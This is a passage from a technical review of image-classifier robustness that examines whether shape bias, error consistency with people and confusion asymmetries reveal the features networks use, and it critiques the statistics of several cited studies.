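| Centre of critical band | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

The correlation between shape bias and robustness disappears without the adversarially trained networks. The correlation among those networks is also misleading. Stronger adversarial training raised shape bias from 0.21 to 0.72 but cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76 to 55 percent, and accuracy on distorted pictures fell with it. On ImageNet-C, the networks kept between 53 and 57 percent of their accuracy on ordinary photographs. The more shape-biased networks were therefore worse at recognising pictures in general, but not noticeably more sensitive to distortion.

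Resistance to adversarial attacks similarly correlates with shape bias across all 48 networks (0.47), but the correlation is not significant in either group alone. Of the four kinds of accuracy, only accuracy on ordinary photographs correlates with shape bias in both groups, and that correlation is negative. Among the 33 other networks, shape bias correlates with better recognition of drawings, paintings and other renditions (0.41), as expected for pictures that lack the usual textures.

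High-frequency bias and the width of the critical band still predict robustness when adversarially trained networks are excluded. But neither measure is independent of the robustness profile, because high-frequency bias is itself accuracy on distorted pictures, and the critical band is derived from accuracy under noise, which is also part of ImageNet-C. These correlations therefore show that one part of a profile can predict another, but not which features produced either part. The high-frequency result is also modest. Even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised only about 9 percent of high-pass pictures on average, and robustness stopped improving once a network could use a little high-frequency detail.

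Individual networks show that shape bias and robustness are only loosely connected. In the table, PixMix, DeepAugment and AugMix are ways of altering training photographs. PixMix mixes them with complex patterns such as fractals.

| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 54% |
| PixMix | 0.23 | 77.4% | 51.9% | 67% |
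| Added noise | 0.51 | 67.2% | 44.4% | 66% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 79% |
| Adversarial, medium strength | 0.54 | 69.1% | 37.5% | 54% |
| Repainted pictures only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 66% |

Three networks with a shape bias of about 0.5 retain 54, 66 and 79 percent of their accuracy. PixMix and training on repainted pictures lead to nearly the same retained accuracy, although one network has a strong texture bias and the other a strong shape bias.

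### A strong correlation across mixed models

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) later found a much closer link in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*. They tested 43 models, including CNNs, ViTs, hybrids of the two and VLMs, and found that cue-conflict shape bias had a rank correlation of 0.79 with robustness averaged over five distortion families.

These models differ in much more than shape bias. The heavily pretrained EVA02-L has a shape bias of 0.54 and a robustness score of 0.80, compared with 0.11 and 0.51 for the much older VGG-16. Better training and more data may have raised both numbers without one causing the other. More data doesn't always raise shape bias, though. Gavrikov and Keuper report that a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional images generally performed better but had the same shape bias as the standard network, 0.21.

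Heinert and colleagues also made their own test pictures. For shape, they smoothed photographs along edges but not across them, which removes texture. For texture, they divided photographs into irregular cells and filled each cell with a random piece of the same photograph. If $Q_S$, $Q_T$ and $Q_O$ are a model's accuracies on the shape pictures, the texture pictures and the originals, their robustness estimate is

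$$R = \frac{Q_S + Q_T}{2\,Q_O}.$$

The estimate correlates at 0.95 with measured robustness, but it is an average of two retained accuracies, so it too predicts a model's performance on some altered pictures from its performance on others. Bias can be measured instead by dividing each accuracy by its average over all models and taking shape's share of the total. That share correlates at only 0.71 with robustness. With the same shape pictures but texture pictures made from shuffled square tiles, the correlation was −0.11, and with diamond-shaped tiles it was −0.52. How well a model copes when either cue is removed is thus a better guide to its robustness than which cue it handles better.

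### Predictions for particular distortions

Average robustness may be the wrong thing to predict, since a bias could help against one distortion and hurt against another. Stylised training, which uses repainted pictures, has roughly this effect. Heinert and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 this way, and its shape bias was 0.83, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary one. Its robustness score was higher on high-pass pictures (0.71 against 0.53) but much lower on blurred ones (0.37 against 0.62). A ViT showed the same pattern.

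A simple theory of shape bias would predict the opposite, since blur removes texture and leaves the coarse outline. People, who strongly prefer shape, do well on blurred pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that their stylised network relies on sharp edges, which blur destroys. "Shape bias" can therefore describe both a network that needs sharp edges and an observer who can recognise objects from a coarse outline, and the two have different robustness profiles.

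Heinert and colleagues studied 23 models that label every pixel of a street scene. Accuracy on texture-free pictures had a rank correlation of 0.90 with robustness to blur and 0.86 with robustness to low contrast, but −0.13 with robustness to high-pass filtering. The link with blur is plausible because removing texture and blurring both smooth away fine surface detail, which also means that the predictor resembles the distortion it predicts.

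*The Shape of Events* comes closer to predicting a robustness profile from a bias. The researchers first trained a network on recordings from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness and so mostly captures edges. They then trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs, partly to imitate that network's answers, and its shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Compared with a standard ResNet-34, it kept more of its accuracy under JPEG compression, which damages fine texture, but less under severe pixelation, which breaks up contours, and less under reduced contrast and elastic warping. This pattern makes sense for a network that depends on edges, but the researchers proposed that explanation after finding some of the effects it covers.

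Other versions of the ResNet-34 in *The Shape of Events* show that a network can get better at recognising shape while getting worse at resisting noise, and vice versa. A network that learned from a teacher trained on edge maps recognised 4 percentage points more sketches than the standard one, but it lost 35.5 points of accuracy to high-frequency noise, compared with 29.6 for the standard one. Adversarial training cut the loss from noise to 1.5 points, but the network then recognised fewer sketches than the standard one. The researchers also point out that stylised training has an advantage on the cue-conflict test, because style transfer produces both the training pictures and the test images. Geirhos and colleagues used two different style-transfer methods to limit this problem, but the pictures are still similar in kind.

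Despite these results, some newer work treats shape bias as a way to improve robustness. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) uses penalties that encourage a network to learn shape, and *ODF-Net* (2026) credits that method with better robustness to common distortions. Such a gain may be useful in practice, but it doesn't show how much of it comes from shape rather than from other effects of the training method.

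### What a missing correlation means

The absence of a correlation doesn't show that a bias has no effect. Gavrikov and Keuper set every correlation that isn't statistically significant to zero. With 33 networks, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only about four times in ten. A rank correlation also misses relationships that rise and then fall, and they found several. Among the adversarially trained networks, for instance, those with a shape bias near 0.5 did better on renditions and against attacks than those well above or below it. Because they averaged over many distortions, their results don't show whether shape bias predicts the pattern of a robustness profile better than its overall level.

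Even if shape bias affects robustness, though, we may not be able to infer a network's bias from its robustness profile. If shape bias makes a network slightly more robust to noise, but varied training images make it much more robust, most networks that withstand noise will do so because of their training images. Robustness to noise is then poor evidence of shape bias. For example, the superposition network was the most robust of Mummadi and colleagues' six networks, but it gave fewer shape answers than any of the others except the one trained on photographs alone.

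*Suppress and Diversify* drops shape and texture altogether and looks for signals inside the network that a distortion barely disturbs. For each filter $P$ in the first stage of a trained ResNet-18, its researchers compared the change in the filter's output with the change that a distortion $h$ made to the picture $x$:

$$\frac{\lVert P(x) - P(h(x)) \rVert}{\lVert x - h(x) \rVert}.$$

The researchers kept either the steadier or the less steady half of the filters, switched off the rest and retrained the final classifier on undistorted pictures. Accuracy fell less across 15 kinds of distortion when they kept the steadier half. Because they switched filters off directly, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation between different networks. But they chose the filters by their steadiness under the distortion itself, so we can't tell from the result which visual features those filters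 detect.

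## What do patterns of error add to accuracy?

Two observers can have the same accuracy while using entirely different features. Suppose two observers sort pictures of cats and elephants, one by shape alone and the other by texture alone. Each gets 84.1 percent of ordinary pictures right, but they mostly fail on different pictures, because most pictures with a misleading shape don't also have a misleading texture. A robustness profile records only how many pictures a system gets wrong under each distortion. Examining which pictures it gets wrong, and what it mistakes them for, can reveal differences that don't show up in these totals.

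### Errors on the same pictures

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure whether two observers fail on the same pictures. They first count the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$, the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. If the errors were unrelated, observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would still agree by chance on a share

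$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If two systems each get 80 of 100 pictures right, by chance they would both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68. If they instead agree on 84, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and they fail together on 12 pictures rather than 4.

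A κ of 1 means two systems always succeed and fail on the same pictures, and 0 means their errors are unrelated. The correction for chance matters most when accuracy is high. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that two systems with 95 percent accuracy agree on at least 90 percent of pictures, even if they never fail on the same one. In that case, their κ is about −0.05.

The two-cue observers show how κ relates to features. Observer C has A's weights, plus random noise on distorted pictures.

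| Pair of observers | Accuracy of each | κ |
|---|---|---|
| One uses only shape, the other only texture | 84.1% | 0 |
| A (mostly shape) and B (mostly texture) | 91.9% | 0.77 |
| Two copies of C, on pictures without texture | 72.6% | 0.36 |

A and B weight the cues in opposite ways but still agree closely, because both respond to the same shape and texture in each picture. The two copies of C use identical features but agree much less, because each has its own noise. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not a sufficient condition for a similar strategy. The copies of C suggest that similar errors may not always be necessary either, at least for observers with internal noise. People presumably have such noise, so the agreement between two people is a fairer target for a network than a κ of 1.

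The 2020 experiments compared 16 ImageNet-trained CNNs with people on conflict images, edge drawings, silhouettes and ordinary photographs. On the conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops that imitate the visual cortex, scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two CNNs with different designs, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) found in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* that eight networks trained without labels failed on the same images as 24 trained with them.

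### How accuracy limits κ

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies. But κ isn't fully independent of accuracy. If one observer gets 95 percent right and the other 70 percent, they must disagree on at least 25 percent of pictures, and κ cannot exceed 0.22. If one of them is always right, κ is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy.

This limit may explain most of the low result on conflict images, where the shape counts as the right answer. In experiments described earlier, an ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape on 11.7 percent of such images, and people did so on 78 percent. With those accuracies, κ could not exceed about 0.07. The measured κ of 0.068 would then reflect only how rarely ResNet-50 names the shape, which its accuracy already shows.

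The limit on κ may also explain a split in the 2021 benchmark. On the five test sets where people were still more accurate than models, Geirhos and colleagues found that a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. On the other 12, more accurate models were no more consistent with people. As a model that trails people improves, its accuracy gets closer to theirs and the highest κ it can reach rises, but when a model already ahead of people improves, the gap widens and that maximum falls.

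*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ using a model of copying. In this model, a second observer copies the first one's result (right or wrong) on a random share of the pictures and answers independently on the rest. If both observers have the same overall accuracy, κ equals the share copied, so a κ of 0.5 corresponds to copying half the results. If their accuracies differ, κ is the copied share multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies. This factor is 1 when the first observer gets exactly half the pictures right, so Klein and colleagues recommend testing networks on pictures that people get right half the time. As a compromise, their rule of thumb for planning experiments is an accuracy of about 75 percent.

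### How reliable are the numbers?

Researchers often reported κ without a margin of error before Klein and colleagues estimated one by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the trials with replacement and recalculating κ each time. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the 95 percent interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. That is roughly as wide as the gap between people and machines in the 2021 data, where a single condition has between 160 and 640 pictures. When accuracy is near perfect or near chance, small samples also give values that are too low, because a resampled observer with no errors produces a κ of 0.

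Averaging over many conditions narrows the intervals. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 benchmark, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than with any model, but each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Across 10,000 resampled rankings, the average rank correlation with the original (Kendall's τ) was 0.88, which means about 94 percent of model pairs kept their order. The broad ranking is stable, but the order of similar models isn't. In Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten except the leader could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, more than any single condition in the benchmark has.

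### Which wrong answer?

Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike. If a person takes a blurred cat for a dog and a network takes it for a truck, κ counts this as agreement. Xu and colleagues add misclassification agreement, which covers only the pictures that both observers get wrong. It applies the same formula as κ, but now the observed agreement is the share of joint errors on which both give the same wrong answer, and the expected agreement is

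$$\tilde{p}_e = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \hat{p}^{A}_i \, \hat{p}^{B}_i,$$

where $\hat{p}^{A}_i$ is how often observer A answers with category $i$ on those pictures.

Suppose two observers both get 50 pictures wrong and give the same wrong answer on 20 of them. If each spreads its answers evenly over the 16 categories, chance agreement is 6 percent and misclassification agreement is 0.36. If both answer "bottle" on 60 percent of these pictures and spread the rest evenly, chance agreement is 37 percent and misclassification agreement falls to 0.05. Correcting for chance thus keeps a shared favourite answer from being mistaken for shared perception. The measure's weakness is that observers make few joint errors on mildly distorted pictures.

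The third measure, class-level error divergence (CLED), doesn't require the two observers to see the same pictures. For each true category $i$, it compares the distributions of the wrong answers, $\pi_i^A$ and $\pi_i^B$, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

$$\mathrm{CLED} = \sum_i w_i \, \mathrm{JSD}(\pi_i^A, \pi_i^B).$$

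The weight $w_i$ is the category's share of all errors. Because CLED uses only the totals, it can also compare people's errors under blur with their errors under noise.

Xu and colleagues used CLED to test whether human errors depend more on the type of distortion or on its difficulty, measured by how far it lowers human accuracy. They calculated CLED between each pair of conditions and checked whether errors were more similar within groups than between them. Grouping by difficulty made a much larger difference (Cohen's d of −0.60) than grouping by distortion type (−0.16), where a negative value means more similar errors within groups.

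This comparison favours difficulty over distortion type in two ways. Each distortion type ranges from barely altered to unrecognisable pictures, while each difficulty group is uniform in difficulty by design. CLED also adds half an error to the count for each of the 16 possible answers, to avoid empty cells. If people make six real errors on a category, the eight added ones outweigh them, and all the mild conditions look alike. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that scarce errors may account for some of the similarity. They also report that some conditions of the same type cluster together under severe distortion. A fairer test would compare distortion types within one level of difficulty, with equal numbers of errors.

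### Thirty-one models compared with people

Xu and colleagues then compared 13 CNNs, nine models listed as ViTs and nine VLMs with people. One of the nine listed ViTs, EfficientNet, is actually a CNN, and it had trained on more data than most of the others. For each model and condition, they averaged its error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided that average by the same score between two people. A ratio of 1 means the model agrees with a person as well as another person does.

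Under the milder, near-OOD distortions, VLMs and CNNs were more closely aligned with people than ViTs were. Under the severe, far-OOD distortions, VLMs and ViTs were equally aligned with people, and both were more closely aligned than CNNs. (The paper's introduction reverses the result for CNNs and ViTs, but the abstract and results section support this version.) The CNNs' error consistency with people fell almost to zero on severe blur and noise. ViTs did best on the three eidolon distortions and VLMs on blur.

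No model reached the human level overall, although several came close on misclassification agreement under mild distortion: when a person and one of these models both got a picture wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. How people agreed with each other also depended on the distortion. At 5 percent contrast, they failed on largely the same pictures but gave different wrong answers. On mild versions of the second eidolon distortion, they were less consistent about which pictures they got wrong, but often gave the same wrong answer.

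Xu and colleagues interpret the reversal between CNNs and ViTs as a sign that the two use different features. The limit on κ offers a simpler explanation for at least part of it. Suppose that people get 80 percent right on mildly distorted pictures, a CNN 85 percent and a ViT 95. The highest possible κ with people is then 0.83 for the CNN and 0.35 for the ViT. If people score 40 percent under severe distortion, a CNN 10 and a ViT 35, the limits are 0.29 and 0.89. These accuracies are invented, but ViTs did tend to be more accurate than CNNs on the easiest pictures. Matching the conditions by human difficulty doesn't remove this problem, because the models' accuracies still differ. Dividing each κ by its highest possible value would test the explanation.

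### Family fingerprints

Each family had its own pattern of alignment across distortions, which Xu and colleagues call a fingerprint. To test for fingerprints, they listed each model's scores across all distortions and measured the distances between the lists. If a family has a fingerprint, its members should lie closer to one another than to other models. A permutation test shuffles the family labels many times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large.

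| Grouping | Mild: p-value | Mild: effect size | Severe: p-value | Severe: effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, into CNNs, ViTs and VLMs | 0.001 | 3.7 | below 0.0005 | 14.9 |
| CNNs, into VGGs, ResNets and so on | 0.005 | 3.1 | below 0.0005 | 4.6 |
| ViTs, into plain ViTs, Swin and so on | 0.336 | 0.4 | 0.057 | 2.0 |
| VLMs, by type of CLIP and BLIP | 0.014 | 2.9 | 0.005 | 3.3 |

The three large families clearly differ, most of all under severe distortion. Grouping EfficientNet with the ViTs would more likely reduce this difference than create it. The test found no reliable subgroups within the ViTs, but with so few models it could easily have missed them. Whether the fingerprints come from architecture or training, they also reflect any effect of accuracy on κ, so VGG-16 and VGG-19 may look alike partly because they are about equally accurate.

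### Confusions as a noisy channel

A confusion matrix has a row for each true category and a column for each answer, and each entry is the share of pictures in that category that received that answer. Engineers describe a noisy telephone line the same way, by the probability that each message sent is received as each possible message. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) applies this idea to people and 18 networks using rate-distortion theory, which describes how much information a channel needs to carry to keep the average cost of its errors below a given level. "Distortion" here means that average cost, not damage to the picture.

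With two equally common categories and a cost of 1 for every error, the necessary information is

$$R(D) = 1 - H(D),$$

where $D$ is the share of errors and $H(D)$ the entropy of an event with that probability. A channel that never fails needs 1 bit per picture, one that fails 11 percent of the time needs about half a bit, and pure guessing needs none.

With 16 categories, some errors may cost more than others, and nobody knows the costs. Caglar and colleagues therefore infer them:

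1. They assume that a system makes the cheapest errors possible for the information it transmits. The probability of answering $y$ to a picture of $x$ is then proportional to $p(y)\,e^{-\lambda \rho(x,y)}$, where $\rho(x,y)$ is the cost of that answer, $p(y)$ how common the answer is overall, and $\lambda$ how strongly the system avoids costly errors.
2. They search for the costs that best reproduce the observed confusion matrix, starting from prior assumptions about what costs are likely.
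3. They keep those costs fixed and vary $\lambda$ from very small to very large. Each value gives one point on a curve of information against average cost.
4. They summarise the curve by its slope (the median steepness), its curvature (how much the steepness varies) and the area under it.

A gentle, even curve can be read as a sign that a system degrades gracefully, and a steep, uneven one as a sign that it fails abruptly. Most families of networks had steeper and more curved lines than people, even after allowing for accuracy. CLIP's accuracy differed from the human level by 2.5 percentage points, which was not significant, but its slope and curvature were both significantly higher. Vision transformers as a family did not differ from people in curvature. Some ResNet-50s trained on mixtures of noise were more accurate than people but had lower curvature.

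Caglar and colleagues also tested whether the curves reflect the networks' internal representations. They measured how differently 15 networks represented each pair of categories and compared this with the inferred costs. The correlation was positive in every network but very weak, with a median of 0.08 near the output. After controlling for accuracy, the area had a stronger correlation, 0.41, with how far apart the categories lay in the layer just before the output. For slope and curvature, that correlation was close to zero.

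### One-way confusions

People rate an ellipse as more similar to a circle than a circle is to an ellipse. Confusions can be asymmetric in the same way. For example, an observer might call 10 percent of cats dogs but only 4 percent of dogs cats. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* measures this asymmetry in two ways. Breadth is the share of the 120 category pairs with any difference between the two directions. Strength is the average size of the difference across those pairs. In the example above, the difference for cats and dogs is 0.06.

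One study used the 2018 experiments, in which different people saw different pictures. Error consistency can't be measured without shared pictures, but confusion matrices can still be compared. People had asymmetric confusions in 71 percent of category pairs and the networks in 54 percent, but the networks' asymmetries were more than three times stronger (0.141 against 0.042). The researchers conclude that people have weak biases across many pairs of categories, while networks concentrate their errors on a few categories. For example, ResNet-152's errors were concentrated on "dog" under one of the eidolon distortions and on bottles, chairs and clocks under high-pass filtering.

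Breadth counts even the smallest difference between two directions, so chance alone will produce a lot of it. Suppose an observer has no directional bias and its errors fall evenly on the 15 wrong categories. With 50 trials per category, roughly what five people provide in one condition, the two directions would still differ in most pairs. The table compares this hypothetical observer with the actual results. "Baseline CNNs" are the three from 2018, "single-distortion" models are ResNet-50s trained on one type of distortion, and "noise-mixture" models are ResNet-50s trained on several.

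| Observer | Accuracy | Breadth | Breadth by chance | Strength | Strength by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| Baseline CNNs | 51% | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.12–0.15 | 0.036 |
| Single-distortion | 79% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Noise-mixture | 78% | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.025 | 0.028 |

The chance figures are rough because they use each group's average accuracy and assume 50 trials for every observer. But they are close to the human results, so most of the "broad but weak" pattern in people could be sampling noise. The baseline CNNs are far from the chance figures, so their collapse into a few answers is real, which agrees with the narrowing of answers that Geirhos and colleagues measured with entropy in 2018. The two groups of ResNet-50s trained on distorted pictures are also near the chance figures. The researchers regard these networks' narrow,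 weak asymmetries as a third way of organising errors, but making fewer errors would produce much the same numbers.

The researchers' own control also supports this. Individual people had a breadth of about 0.32, and the breadth of the pooled human data fell to 0.33 when they cut the data down to one person's number of trials. They therefore treat breadth as a property of the group and rely on strength for individuals. Each person's strength was between 0.024 and 0.043, well below that of the baseline CNNs.

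Fifteen newer models, including CLIP and other ViTs, also had narrower and stronger asymmetries than people, even the models with the highest error consistency with people. But this test used about 308 trials per category for people and only about 77 for the models. Breadth rises and strength falls with more trials, so the comparison exaggerates both differences. People do show some real directional bias. Their strength was 0.022, about twice what an unbiased observer would produce with that many trials. People also returned to the same favourite wrong category more consistently across distortions than the 2018 networks did.

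### Testing the inferred costs and curves

The rate-distortion method infers 256 costs from one confusion matrix, and the answer may not be unique. If an observer never mistakes a clock for a bear, any sufficiently high cost for that error fits the data equally well, so the prior assumptions determine the value. To test how well the method works, the researchers simulated 1,800 observers with known costs and tried to recover those costs from the simulated data. They recovered weak asymmetries spread over many pairs moderately well at best. When they gave the simulated observers a few strong favourite answers, as the networks seem to have, they could not recover the directional part of the costs at any sample size. They therefore claim to recover only the three summary numbers, not the true costs.

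Curvature and slope also depend on the chosen range of $\lambda$. Changing the range shifted curvature by up to four orders of magnitude and also affected slope, although the ranking of conditions remained fairly stable. The area changed by less than 4 percent. The first study found that an untrained ResNet-50 had about 19,000 times the human curvature, but that figure has little meaning outside the range of $\lambda$ used to calculate it.

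The link between asymmetry and the curves mostly disappears after accuracy is controlled for. In the three baseline CNNs, more asymmetry went with a smaller area (rank correlations of −0.39 to −0.43), and in ResNet-50s trained on distorted pictures the correlation was −0.73. But a system that fails more often tends to have both more asymmetry and a smaller area. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found no reliable link with area in people or in the baseline CNNs. In the distortion-trained networks the link remained but reversed, with more asymmetry going with a larger area. Asymmetry had no significant link with curvature in any group. Caglar and colleagues had written in the other study that concentrated errors predict both area and curvature "above and beyond accuracy", but the new results largely do not support that claim.

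The simulations still show that the organisation of errors can affect the curve independently of accuracy. At matched accuracy, spreading weak one-way biases over many pairs enlarged the area, while concentrating them on a few answers reduced it. However, the simulated observers had those biases by design, so the results are not evidence that the difference between people and networks arises in this way.

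## Does a profile come from a network's architecture or from its training?

A single network's profile can reflect either its learner or its training data, so researchers who want to trace a difference between profiles to inductive bias have to train different learners on the same pictures. Any cropping, blurring or recolouring also has to be the same for every learner, because it changes the training data. Each learner needs its own tuning, since settings that suit a CNN can make a ViT perform badly. Each also has to be trained several times from different random starting weights, or seeds, because even identical training setups produce slightly different networks.

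Let $P_{A,s}$ be the profile of learner $A$ after training with seed $s$, and let $d$ measure the distance between two profiles. On a given dataset, learners $A$ and $B$ have different biases if

$$\overline{d(P_{A,s},\,P_{B,s'})} \;\gg\; \overline{d(P_{A,s},\,P_{A,s'})} \ \text{ and } \ \overline{d(P_{B,s},\,P_{B,s'})},$$

where the bars are averages over pairs of seeds. If two CNNs that differ only in their seeds lie 1 point apart, and a CNN and a ViT lie 1.2 points apart, the architecture has made hardly any difference. The reverse experiment keeps the learner and changes the data, which measures the effect of training. Few studies meet all of these conditions. The family fingerprints that Xu and colleagues found, for example, compare VLMs with networks that had trained on different pictures.

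### One architecture, nine training sets

Geirhos and colleagues ran the reverse experiment in 2018. They trained nine ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each reduced to 16 outputs, one per everyday category. Each network trained on only one kind of picture: ordinary colour photographs, greyscale ones, or pictures with one distortion such as blur, rotation or noise. The researchers left out eidolon distortions because generating them for a whole training set took too long.

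Each network far outperformed people on the type of image it had trained on. The architecture can therefore handle all of these distortions, and ordinary ResNets score poorly because of what they learned. But training on one distortion improved performance only slightly on a few others and reduced it on some. On uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, every network scored close to chance unless it had trained on that type of noise.

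Mixing distortions did not solve the problem. Networks trained half on uniform noise and half on something else improved, but they had also trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100, and longer training on uniform noise alone also brought a gain. Two more networks trained on every kind of picture except those with one type of noise. They reached high accuracy on all eight kinds they had trained on, but on the missing noise they scored more than 50 points below a network trained specifically on it. The researchers trained only one network per condition, but differences between random seeds are very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

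The salt-and-pepper specialist's profile mainly reflects which distortion was in its training set. The network beats people on salt-and-pepper noise but fails on uniform noise. Someone who didn't know how it was trained would conclude, by Xu and colleagues' rule, that it uses features that people neglect and also relies heavily on features that uniform noise disrupts. These conclusions hardly fit together, because the two noises presumably hide much the same detail.

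The experiment does show that the learner's robustness spreads little from one distortion to another. This was true of all of these networks, whatever their training data. It may be a bias of the ResNet-50 design or of its training procedure, and finding out which would require training other learners on the same nine sets.

### Training pictures that resemble the test

Robustness to one distortion does carry over to others that are similar enough. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several augmentations, which are random changes that make the training pictures more varied. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none of the training sets contained. Shifts, rotations and similar geometric changes helped a great deal, while colour changes did not. The training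 procedure overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks like motion blur.

To measure such resemblance, they describe an alteration $t$ by how it moves pictures in the last hidden layer $\hat f$ of a trained network:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\bigr].$$

The distance from a set of augmentations $\mathbb{A}$ to a test distortion $c$ is the distance from the distortion's average position to the closest single augmentation:

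$$d(\mathbb{A}, c) = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \bigl\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}[f(c)] \bigr\rVert.$$

They use the closest augmentation rather than the average one because networks learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

Mintun and colleagues then trained the same architecture on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of 15 distortions, the rank correlation between a network's error and the distance from its training pictures to the distorted ones was above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions. The links between particular augmentations and distortions were also plausible. Including "solarize", which inserts bright pixels, brought the training pictures closer to impulse noise but not to motion blur, while sideways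 shifts brought them closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise. Results were similar when a different network was used to measure distance.

These findings weaken the common safeguard of removing the test distortions from the training augmentations. Yin and colleagues, for example, removed the brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment, but the remaining operations may produce similar pictures. Mintun and colleagues therefore built new test sets from distortions far from those in ImageNet-C. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did much worse on these sets, though some still beat ordinary training. According to *Suppress and Diversify*, augmentation remains a dominant approach to robustness, so many published profiles probably reflect some overlap between training and test pictures. Profiles of models trained on web images are even harder to interpret, because a few noisy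 photographs among millions might be enough to affect them.

### Noise training reverses an ordering

If people and networks differ on which of two distortions is harder, that should be better evidence about features than a difference in overall accuracy. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, found such a difference with two types of noise. Pixel noise gives every pixel its own random value. The other type, made by scrambling the phases of an image, forms cloudy patterns with as much coarse structure as a photograph. The researchers mixed each type with 800 photographs from 16 categories and varied the photograph's share of the mixture from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only photograph). The table gives the share at which an observer got half the answers right, so lower is better.

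| Observers | Pixel noise | Cloudy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| 8 standard CNNs | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People had more trouble with cloudy noise than with pixel noise, while the opposite was true for seven of the eight networks. The obvious explanation is that the networks rely on fine detail, which pixel noise obscures, and people rely on coarse structure, which cloudy noise resembles.

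Jang and colleagues then took one of the eight, VGG-19, and trained it further on clean pictures and on both types of noise. It now did better under pixel noise than under cloudy noise, as people do, and it beat all 20 people on both. The original ordering therefore did not come from the architecture. The new ordering may come from the noise itself. Pixel noise is independent at each pixel, so averaging over a small area removes much of it, and a network that has learned to average will do better under it than under cloudy noise.

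The obvious reading may still be correct for the untreated network, since training changed what the network computes. The first layer's weights hardly changed, but those of layers 2 to 17 did, and the trained network's greater resistance to noise appeared from the fourth layer onwards. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore rely on different features, and a profile that correctly describes one network's reliance gives no information about the other's.

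Noise training also brought the network closer to people on individual pictures. In another experiment, 20 people watched each photograph emerge gradually from pixel noise and stopped the display when they recognised it. The noise levels at which they stopped it correlated at 0.53 with the thresholds of the noise-trained VGG-19, compared with 0.24 for a VGG-19 trained for equally long on clean pictures. Two halves of the human group correlated at 0.94 with each other, so the noise-trained network left most of the human pattern unexplained.

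Unlike Geirhos and colleagues, Jang and colleagues found that robustness to one type of noise carried over to another. Networks trained on pixel noise also did well on salt-and-pepper noise, and a network trained on both recognised vehicles in rain, snow or fog better than a standard one. Their networks were first trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while the 2018 networks were trained from scratch. Jang and colleagues also used a different pixel noise, with values drawn from a bell curve. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so the narrow robustness found in 2018 may not hold for every way of training a CNN.

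### Augmentation and texture bias

Hermann and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for texture bias, changing the augmentation of a ResNet-50 step by step and measuring its shape bias on conflict images. The standard recipe trains on random crops that may cover as little as 8 percent of a picture. Such crops often cut up an object's outline but leave its texture intact, so the researchers suspected that cropping teaches networks to rely on texture. Each row of the table adds a change to those above it.

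| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

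Augmentation alone turned a texture-biased network into a shape-biased one. Accuracy on sketches rose by 8 points. The first change added 6 of these points but barely changed shape bias. The later changes more than doubled shape bias but added about 2 points, which again suggests that shape bias predicts robustness poorly.

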